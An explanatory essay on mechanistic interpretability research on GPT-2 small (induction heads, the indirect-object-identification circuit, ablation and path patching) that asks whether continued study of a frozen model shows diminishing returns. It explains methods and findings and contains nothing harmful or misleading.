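# Interpretability research on GPT-2 small as evidence about diminishing returns

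## GPT-2 small and the question its study can answer

GPT-2 small is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. OpenAI released it in 2019 as the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters (or weights), the numbers that a model learns in training and computes with afterwards, and these have not changed since its release. Researchers still publish on it, although far more capable models now exist. Most of this research is in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's behavior by the computations its internal parts carry out. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version.

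When researchers keep studying a model that doesn't change, does each further study teach them less? The answer bears on proposals to pause the development of stronger AI. During such a pause, researchers would have frozen models to work on, whose weights are fixed and which nobody may replace with better ones. If studying a frozen model teaches researchers little after the first few years, the later years of a long pause would add little understanding.

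### One prompt through the model

The easiest way to start understanding GPT-2 small is to follow one sentence through it. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example that comes with the widely used software library TransformerLens, uses a sentence that begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting it indirect object identification, or IOI.

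The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This sentence makes 16, and the demo puts a start marker in front of them. For each token the model looks up a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector for the token's position. The result is the beginning of a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer then adds to the sum twice. In the notation of Rai and colleagues,

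$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the running sum for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP adds.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a "query" vector $q_i$ from the current token's running sum, and a "key" $k_j$ and a "value" $v_j$ from the sum of every token $j$ up to and including the current one. It compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

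$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The MLP, a layer of neurons that comes after the heads, processes each token position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

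Each part of the model can only add to the running sum, so a later head can cancel an earlier head's output only by adding its opposite. After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the sum at the last position by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score (a logit) for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A final softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In the demo, "Mary" scores 18.09, "the" 15.38 and "John" 15.35, which gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and the other two between 4% and 5% each.

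Because the final state is a sum and the last stage is linear, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalization, researchers can split the score for "Mary" into contributions from each head, each MLP and the original token. They can also read the partial sum at intermediate layers. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist did this by applying the unembedding to GPT-2's intermediate layers, which gave a provisional list of next words at each depth. This technique is now known as the logit lens.

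Most experiments on IOI measure the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. For this sentence it is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, so "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John" ($e^{2.74} \approx 15.5$). A single score means little alone, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but subtracting one score from another cancels that constant. The difference also separates the choice between the two names from other parts of the prediction, such as whether the next word should be a name at all or a word like "the" or "her".

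The logit difference is still noisy on any one sentence. TransformerLens gives it for four sentences, each in two versions with the names exchanged, and the average is 3.55. But "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Sid gave an apple to" yields 1.72, and the version in which Dan gives the apple yields 5.28. These correspond to probability ratios of about 6 and nearly 200, though a person would call the two versions the same problem. Some of this variation has nothing to do with grammar. The model's last normalization step raises "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" in any sentence, and exchanging the names is meant to cancel such effects.

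### Ablation, patching and circuits

Splitting the final score by component shows which components contribute directly to the answer, but not which earlier ones supply the information they use. To find those, researchers change the model's internal activations while it runs. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3.0. A late attention head, the copier, contributes 2.5 of this difference by copying a name into the prediction, and everything else contributes 0.5. An early head, the detector, adds nothing to either name's score. It records that "John" has occurred before, and the copier depends on that record to copy "Mary" rather than "John".

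| Intervention | From the copier | From everything else | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ablate the copier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablate the detector | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch the detector from a prompt where Mary gives the drink | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Keep only detector and copier | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Ablating a component means removing its contribution, for example by replacing its output with its average over many prompts. Ablating the copier lowers the total of 3.0 by 2.5, as its direct contribution would suggest. Ablating the detector also lowers the total by 2.5, because without the detector's record the copier copies both names equally and its effects cancel. The two reductions add up to 5.0, which is more than the total, so one cannot read ablation results as shares of it, even in a case this simple.

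Patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on another prompt. For example, we can put the detector's output from the sentence in which Mary gives the drink into the run on the original sentence. The record now has "Mary" as the repeated name, the copier copies "John", and the difference falls to −2.0. Ablation showed that the model needs the detector for this task, and patching shows more specifically that the detector's output determines which name scores higher. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term more broadly and counts ablation by zeros or noise as a kind of patching too.

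The detector, the copier and the connection between them form a circuit, a subset of the model's components and their connections that is said to carry out one behavior. The last row of the table shows the usual check, which is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behavior survives. Here it is 2.5 out of 3.0, or 83%. Researchers call this faithfulness. The real circuit for IOI is much larger, with 26 attention heads in 7 classes according to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the paper that described it.

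### Why this model

Each of these experiments requires access to the model's weights and a way to interrupt its computation, which rules out models that companies offer only as a service. GPT-2 small's weights are public and take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter, so the model runs on a single ordinary graphics card. The TransformerLens library then removed most of the programming. One command loads the model, and another runs a prompt and stores every intermediate value. The library's stated purpose is to minimize the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result.

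Researchers also kept using GPT-2 small out of habit, and once several groups had worked on it, a newcomer could check a result against theirs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of the field, compares this with the way biologists concentrate on fruit flies and mice. But the survey calls for a model that is open, cheap, representative of many systems, reproducible from public training data, and available in several copies trained from different random starting points, and it says GPT-2 meets only some of these conditions. OpenAI never published the training text. It also released only one trained copy of GPT-2 small, so nobody can tell from that model alone which of its features are accidents of a single training run.

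Researchers disagree about how far findings from GPT-2 small carry over to other models. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how such models learn artificial languages unlike any human one, also likens GPT-2 small to laboratory mice. It asserts that results transfer easily to most large language models because they share the same basic architecture, and it counts the model's weakness as an advantage because a stronger model might pass the test by memorizing. *MIB* includes GPT-2 small because it has been studied so much, but adds that its mechanisms may differ qualitatively from those of much more capable models. A shared architecture does not settle the question, because it fixes what kinds of parts a model has, while training determines what they do. Rai and colleagues point out that if circuits do not recur from one model to the next, researchers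 will have to start over with each.

GPT-2 small is useful for studying diminishing returns because its weights never changed. In most AI research, the models under study improve every few months, so one cannot tell whether a new finding came from better methods or from a new model that made it visible. Whatever researchers learned about GPT-2 small in 2025 was there to find in 2019. The record therefore loosely resembles a natural experiment, since the model stayed constant without an experimenter arranging it. However, the number of people working on the model rose and fell, they brought in methods that others had developed elsewhere, and many left for larger models because those seemed more important. A year with few findings could mean that there was little left to learn about GPT-2 small or that the people who might have learned it were busy with other work.

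### What "diminishing returns" can mean

People who say that this research has reached diminishing returns may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim closest to the economist's sense of diminishing returns is that insight per paper has fallen, meaning that each further unit of effort yields less new and lasting knowledge of how the model works. A finding that later work overturns should not count in full. Insight per paper could fall even while most of the model remains unexplained, if the remaining behaviors are the hard ones. It could also fall without reducing the value for safety, for example if the few late findings include a reliable test for false explanations, which people can then use on other models.

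Or the claim may be that each paper now does less for safety. Suppose researchers kept explaining one grammatical habit of GPT-2 small after another at a steady pace. Insight per paper would not have fallen, but once researchers had learned the general lessons about method, explaining another habit of a weak 2019 model would tell them little about whether a far stronger system was deceiving its users. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, already treats insight and usefulness separately. One participant thought current work was neither useful nor able to explain much of what goes on inside models, but allowed that a method far from useful could become useful by slowly growing more powerful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how an interpretability team gave up the ambition of complete reverse-engineering for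 work that it could test on tasks relevant to safety. That change reflects a judgment about which work is worth the effort, and does not imply that the older kind had stopped producing discoveries.

The strongest claim is that nothing is left to find. This could be true even if returns never fell. A survey team that maps ten square miles of an island every week has constant returns until the map is complete, and the last sheet may be as useful to sailors as the first. Falling returns also don't show that the work is nearly finished. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay from an earlier project that studied a single image-recognition model in detail, says that its authors had "only scratched the surface" of that model.

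### A test from 2022

Soon after the IOI paper came out, Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* presented its circuit to other researchers as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in any real model. In the comments on that post, a reader who was neither Nanda nor an author of the paper doubted that detailed mechanistic understanding would extend to complicated matters such as deception. Asked what evidence would count against this doubt, the reader proposed a way to tell whether such work was making progress.

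The answer described a hypothetical project that would extend ROME, a method for editing a fact stored in a model, from one MLP layer to larger parts of the network. The reader would see strong evidence for the approach if the work needed to understand the result grew more slowly than the range of examples people wanted to explain. In the opposite outcome, the work would stay hard, because each new behavior might be a problem unrelated to the previous ones or, worse, the easy ones might run out.

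The test also applies to a whole research record. Let $W(n)$ be the total work it takes to explain $n$ behaviors, and suppose the first takes 100 days. If total work grows with the square root of $n$, a hundred behaviors take 1,000 days, an average of ten each, and the approach passes. If every behavior is a new problem of the same size, they take 10,000 days. If the easy ones go first and work grows as $n^{1.5}$, they take 100,000. Returns diminish only in the third case. In the second, the hundredth explanation takes as long as the first, but the approach still fails because a large model has far more than a hundred behaviors. So even if insight per paper held steady on GPT-2 small, that would not be enough for the method to pass.

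Nobody can compute $W(n)$ for GPT-2 small, because papers do not report how many hours the work took and there is no agreed way to count behaviors (IOI with the names in a different order could count as the same behavior or a second one). Researchers also tend to choose behaviors that look explicable, so the early results took less work than a random sample of behaviors would have. But if work grows more slowly than results, the papers should show explanations being reused. If one group works out what a head does in one task, the head should turn up doing the same thing in another, and a second group should be able to use the first group's explanation without starting again.

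## Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If token B follows token A in a text and A later appears again, an induction head raises the score of B as the next token. Induction heads were the first major finding about how GPT-2 small computes its predictions, although researchers discovered them while studying other models.

### How an induction head works

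If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches another "Mrs", it may predict that the name will recur. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into pieces, starting with "D", so to make this prediction the model should raise the score of "D". To do this with attention, it has to find the earlier "D", but the token itself doesn't show that "Mrs" came before it.

Two heads solve this together. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. At "D", it records in the running sum that the preceding token was "Mrs". The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Mrs", its query matches any key that contains a record of a preceding "Mrs", so it attends to "D" and copies "D" into the prediction.

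Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked this out by separating two things that every head does. Where a head attends depends on the score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the running sum at the current position and $x_j$ the running sum at an earlier one. This is the product of query and key from before, written out in terms of the weights, and Elhage and colleagues call it the query-key (QK) circuit. What the head adds when it attends to position $j$ is $W_O W_V x_j$, the output-value (OV) circuit.

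Now let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the vectors for the two tokens, and let $P$ be the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. If we ignore position vectors, MLPs and normalization, the running sum at B after the previous-token head has run is $e_B + P e_A$. The induction head's score from the second A to B then contains the term

$$e_A^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K P\right) e_A$$

After training, the matrix in brackets makes this term large when the same token is on both sides and small otherwise. The head therefore attends to B, and the unembedding $W_U$ turns its output into the scores $W_U W_O W_V e_B$, which are highest for B. Because the rule only requires the same token on both sides, it works for tokens that never appeared together in training.

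The account also implies that a one-layer model can't have induction heads. In the first layer, the running sum at B contains only B's own vector and its position, because there is no earlier head to add the record.

### From toy models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in deliberately simple models, with at most two layers and no MLPs. In the two-layer model, several second-layer heads read from a single previous-token head in the first layer. To test the theory, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually go together was no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They later found a bug in their software that had hidden some of the connections. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last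 several tokens, so the two-step account was slightly too simple even for this toy model.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then proposed the much broader idea that induction heads might also be responsible for most of the in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts better the more text it has already read. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

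"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower their loss was at position 500 in a text than at position 50. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm). At 0.4 nats, the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same narrow window. The one-layer models showed neither change.

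Induction heads and in-context learning may form together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link by altering the architecture. They let each key mix in the key of the preceding token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed heads one at a time in small models, and almost all of the in-context learning in the small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads.

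For the full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations. The evidence there was the timing, seen through only about 15 snapshots per model, and a few chosen examples. One head in the largest model attended from words in one language to the matching words in another, and it also passed the test for an induction head on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence like this:

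| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

I.e. the claim that mattered most for large models had the weakest support, and they said so.

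Anthropic had trained all 34 models itself, and GPT-2 small was not among them. The first major insight about GPT-2 small therefore came from studying other models, so it doesn't count as a return on effort spent studying GPT-2 small. Researchers could not have reached it in the same way from GPT-2 small alone, because the experiments required training new models and saving them at many stages.

It's also unclear how much of the mechanism GPT-2 shares, as well as the behavior. Olsson and colleagues mention evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to build induction heads, which they call pointer arithmetic. Suppose A is at positions 5 and 20, and B is at position 6. An earlier head attends from position 20 to position 5 and copies the position vector there. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 6. It reaches B as before, but the earlier head has stored its information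 at the second A instead of at B. Their own models couldn't do this because, unlike GPT-2, they did not add position vectors to the running sum.

### Finding them in GPT-2 small

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, so the definition covers both mechanisms. A head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). For a sequence of $N$ random tokens followed by the same $N$ tokens again, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes the first score as an average over the second copy:

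$$\text{prefix matching} = \operatorname*{mean}_{1 \le k < N}\; a(N+k \to k+1)$$

Here $a(s \to t)$ is the weight that the head at position $s$ gives to position $t$, and $k+1$ is the position just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. A head that always put all its attention on the right token would score 1. The copying score is a separate requirement because a head can attend to the right token and then lower that token's score, as Olsson and colleagues found in some of their larger models.

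Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the attention test on 12 models, including GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences per model, each made of 50 random tokens repeated once. They count the top 2% of heads as induction heads, which is about three of GPT-2 small's 144. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, counts five. The scores vary continuously, so the number depends on the cutoff.

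Ranking heads by how much copying suffers when each is removed selects a different set of heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, on prompts that list four common words and then repeat the first three. The model completes these correctly 99.5% of the time. Removing the five heads that mattered most lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third, compared with an average of 0.029 for five random heads. Three of the five are in the first layer, where no induction head can exist. They presumably supply something that later heads need, like the invented detector in the earlier example. Removing all five also made the right answers to simple sums less likely. In a larger rerun, the five again did more damage to copying than random heads did,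 but Huang could not show that the damage was specific to copying, because the gap between their effect on copying and their effect on arithmetic was not reliably wider than the gap for random heads ($p = 0.274$). An induction head may rank low on this measure because other heads do the same work.

Huang also found an easily made mistake in existing ablation code. GPT-2's software combines the outputs of a layer's 12 heads with one matrix multiplication. The faulty code zeroed a twelfth of the result, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Its estimates had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and none of its top five heads were among the correct five.

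### Learning from examples in the prompt

Most people who write about in-context learning mean that a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, which is more specific than falling loss. For example, a model shown "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" answers "late". Literal copying doesn't help much here, since "late" isn't in the prompt.

Function vector heads, which other researchers described in 2023 and 2024, seem to do this instead. They produce a compact representation of the task. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt scrambled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If the right answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

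Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads in all 12 models. In this initial test, removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads, which agreed with earlier studies. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. When they spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Sparing the top induction heads did not similarly reduce the harm from removing function vector heads.

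On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the order reversed in models larger than about 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the gap shrank with size. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two papers therefore comes from two meanings of "in-context learning". *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in three other models. Function vector heads mattered more for learning from examples in all three. The damage from removing induction heads grew with position in the text, and in two of the models it eventually exceeded the damage from removing function vector heads.

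The evidence from GPT-2 small doesn't clearly support either side. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, including GPT-2 small, removing induction heads while sparing function vector heads, or the reverse, had no clear effect on the loss measure beyond that of removing random heads. This is a surprisingly weak result for induction heads, which were supposed to explain that measure. The experiment spared induction heads that also ranked among the top function vector heads, so it doesn't show that the model's induction heads contribute nothing. But I know of no ablation that establishes, for GPT-2 small, the original claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning.

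Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head across training checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, but none had changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps the model learn a better mechanism, which then partly replaces it. Nobody can check this in GPT-2 small because OpenAI released only the final weights.

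### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that heads that copy literally often also match by meaning, as their translating head did. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested this in four models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the two kinds of head were mostly separate. They looked for heads that copy a whole word even when the tokenizer splits it, as with "w", "ax", "wing". If a head's output just before the word begins makes the second piece more likely, the head is probably copying the whole word. The heads that did this best overlapped little with those that were best at copying random tokens.

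After Feucht and colleagues removed the token-copying heads from Llama-2-7b, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Removing the concept-copying heads instead made it less accurate on translation, synonyms and antonyms, though it could still copy nonsense. Results for one of the four models, Pythia, were less clear. When Llama-2-7b was asked to repeat a sentence with 32 token-copying heads removed, it produced a paraphrase.

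Patching gave more direct evidence of what information the concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and put them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads between translation prompts changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

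So the broad hypothesis of 2022 has split into at least three parts, with some heads copying tokens, others copying meanings and others representing the task. The evidence for concept heads, the ones that copy meanings, comes from models about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small, so it would be a guess to say that GPT-2 small has them too.

### What survived

The original account of literal copying has held up. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and made the largest much worse, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

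Wang provides the best recent evidence for GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues had measured how strongly one head reads what another writes by multiplying their weight matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. Wang extended this score to every pair of components in the model, without running the model on any text. The strongest links between heads included the known induction circuits, although the method used no information about which heads belonged to them. One cluster of linked heads contained all five induction heads, and removing the cluster reduced the model's ability to copy from context by 94.7%. The cluster also contains other heads, including two from the IOI circuit, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the induction heads alone.

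Wang then used the same scores to pick the two of GPT-2 small's 768 running-sum dimensions that seemed most important for induction. Deleting such a pair removed between 82% and 96% of the models' induction ability in six models, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is the kind of reuse that the 2022 test required. Researchers can now use a score invented for toy models in 2021 to map all of GPT-2 small in 15 seconds, and the same procedure works on a model more than fifty times as large.

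## The circuit for indirect object identification

Unlike induction heads, the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) came from studying GPT-2 small itself. Kevin Wang and four colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described it in 2022 in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To their knowledge, nobody had yet explained a language model's behavior from input to output in as much detail.

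### The task and a rule that solves it

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to".

The Redwood team generated prompts like this one from 15 templates, using random names, places and objects and varying whether the repeated name came first or second. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient because it compares "Mary" only with "John". The average probability of the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the task, presumably because it counts a prompt as a failure whenever any other token scores highest.

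Three steps are enough to solve these prompts:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The rule doesn't depend on the verb, so following it doesn't require understanding who is giving what to whom. The team claimed that a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small carries out roughly these steps.

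### Path patching

Ablating a head shows its total effect, which includes everything that later heads do differently as a result. This is why ablating the detector in the earlier example did as much damage as ablating the copier. To separate direct from indirect effects, the team introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) on one chosen input further along (the receiver). It works like this:

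1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs and layer norms recompute, and record what the receiver would now get.
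3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference is the effect of that connection.

If the receiver is the final running sum, the result is the sender's direct effect on the prediction. If the receiver is a later head's query, the result is how much the sender affects the prediction by changing where that head attends. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single connections to any set of paths through a network.

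The second prompt needs three different names so that none repeats. The team learned this after mistakenly ablating heads by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary IOI prompts. Every one of those prompts repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that a name had occurred twice, and ablating the heads that detect repetition seemed to do little. The team then switched to averages over prompts with three different names, computed separately for each template to keep the grammar the same.

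### Backwards from the output

The team traced the prediction back, one stage at a time, through the earlier heads it depended on. They labeled heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which the team called name movers, did the most to raise "Mary" above "John" directly. At the last token they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy whatever name they attend to, the team passed the vectors of many names through each head's output-value matrix and then the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the right name but lower its score. The team speculated that these negative name movers protect the model from large losses when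 it is confidently wrong.

The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so something must direct their attention to "Mary". Path patching into their queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which attend from the last token to the second "John". When the team patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team therefore called these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

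The S-inhibition heads steer other heads away from the first "John" without attending to it, so they must get its location from somewhere else. Path patching into their values identified two groups of heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate token heads, mainly 0.1 and 3.0, attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads, mainly 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". They can find "went" because the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 copy information about the first "John" to that position.

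An induction head in this position would normally raise the score of "went". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads also use its output, which indicates that "John" is a repeated name and where it first occurred. The 2021 discovery was therefore reusable, as the 2022 test required, but the team still had to work out the heads' new role. They also looked for pointer arithmetic, which Olsson and colleagues had mentioned as a second way to build induction heads in GPT-2, but found no significant sign of it. On this task, the induction heads therefore seem to use the two-step mechanism from the toy models.

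The team then ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The team added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit, using a cutoff for effect size that they described as arbitrary.

| Class | Heads | Attends | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | records that "John" preceded "went" |
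| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | marks "John" as repeated and gives its location |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | the same |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from "to" to the second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | raises "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from "to" to "Mary" | lowers "Mary" |
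| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | replaces the name movers after ablation |

These 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The team preferred to count each head only at the token where it acts, which makes the circuit 1.1% of all pairs of heads and positions. The team drew the circuit's boundary differently in the abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild*, where the circuit has 28 heads instead of 26.

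### The position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways. They could pass on the name to avoid (a token signal) or the place to avoid (a position signal). To separate these, the team took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered prompts and patched them into the original run. For example, exchanging the first two names reverses the position signal while keeping "John" as the repeated name. The logit differences came out like this:

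| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six numbers fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. Position has more than twice the weight of the name, and reversing both signals makes the model prefer "John" about as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

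The team did not know what the position signal consisted of. When they took the signal from prompts with a longer opening, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after), so they ruled out absolute position and guessed that the signal was the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Two years later, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied the signal using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It found instead that the relevant features depended on whether the repeated name had first come before or after "and".

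The researchers then tested this without the autoencoders by patching, at the second "John", the outputs of the two layers that contain induction heads. In one test they changed the names and inserted filler that altered both the absolute positions and the distance, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where deleting those outputs scores 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The correction replaced one detail of the 2022 account and kept the order of the steps.

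### Three tests of the circuit

The backup heads had surprised the team, so they wanted a way to tell whether a circuit was missing anything. They defined $F(C)$ as the average logit difference when the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and all other heads give their average outputs. The MLPs keep running. $M$ is the full model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit after ablating a set of heads $K$.

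The first criterion is faithfulness. It requires a small value of

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test while leaving out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, each enough on its own to give a logit difference of 3. A circuit with only the first route is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute most incompleteness to either-or arrangements like this, because a search for the smallest faithful circuit needs to keep only one of the alternatives.

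The completeness criterion therefore requires that the circuit and the model remain similar under every ablation. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the team sampled them. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did ablating one whole class at a time. They then searched for bad cases by building up $K$ one head at a time, each time choosing from a random handful the head that seemed to widen the gap most. This greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference.

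The third criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude heads that do nothing. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. For instance, after the other three induction heads are gone, ablating 5.5 lowers the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97, which is 32% of the full model's value. For backup head 9.0, the best set they found gave a change from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1%. All 26 heads reached at least 1%. Minimality is a much easier test than completeness, since one favorable set per head is enough to pass it, while a single bad set is enough to fail completeness.

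The team also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative heads, the backup heads and three heads with less distinct attention patterns. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it did worse when the team ablated random sets or whole classes of heads. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large gaps.

The likely reason is that the 13 extra heads fix only one weakness. Ten of them either stand in for the name movers or oppose them, so they help most when an ablation removes the name movers. The greedy search isn't limited to such ablations. All four published sets include at least one previous-token head and one induction head. This suggests that the full model has other ways of detecting a repeated name, which both circuits lack, but the team could not interpret the sets and left them for later work. The score also records only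 the largest gap found, so one serious omission can make a fairly complete circuit score as badly as a sparse one.

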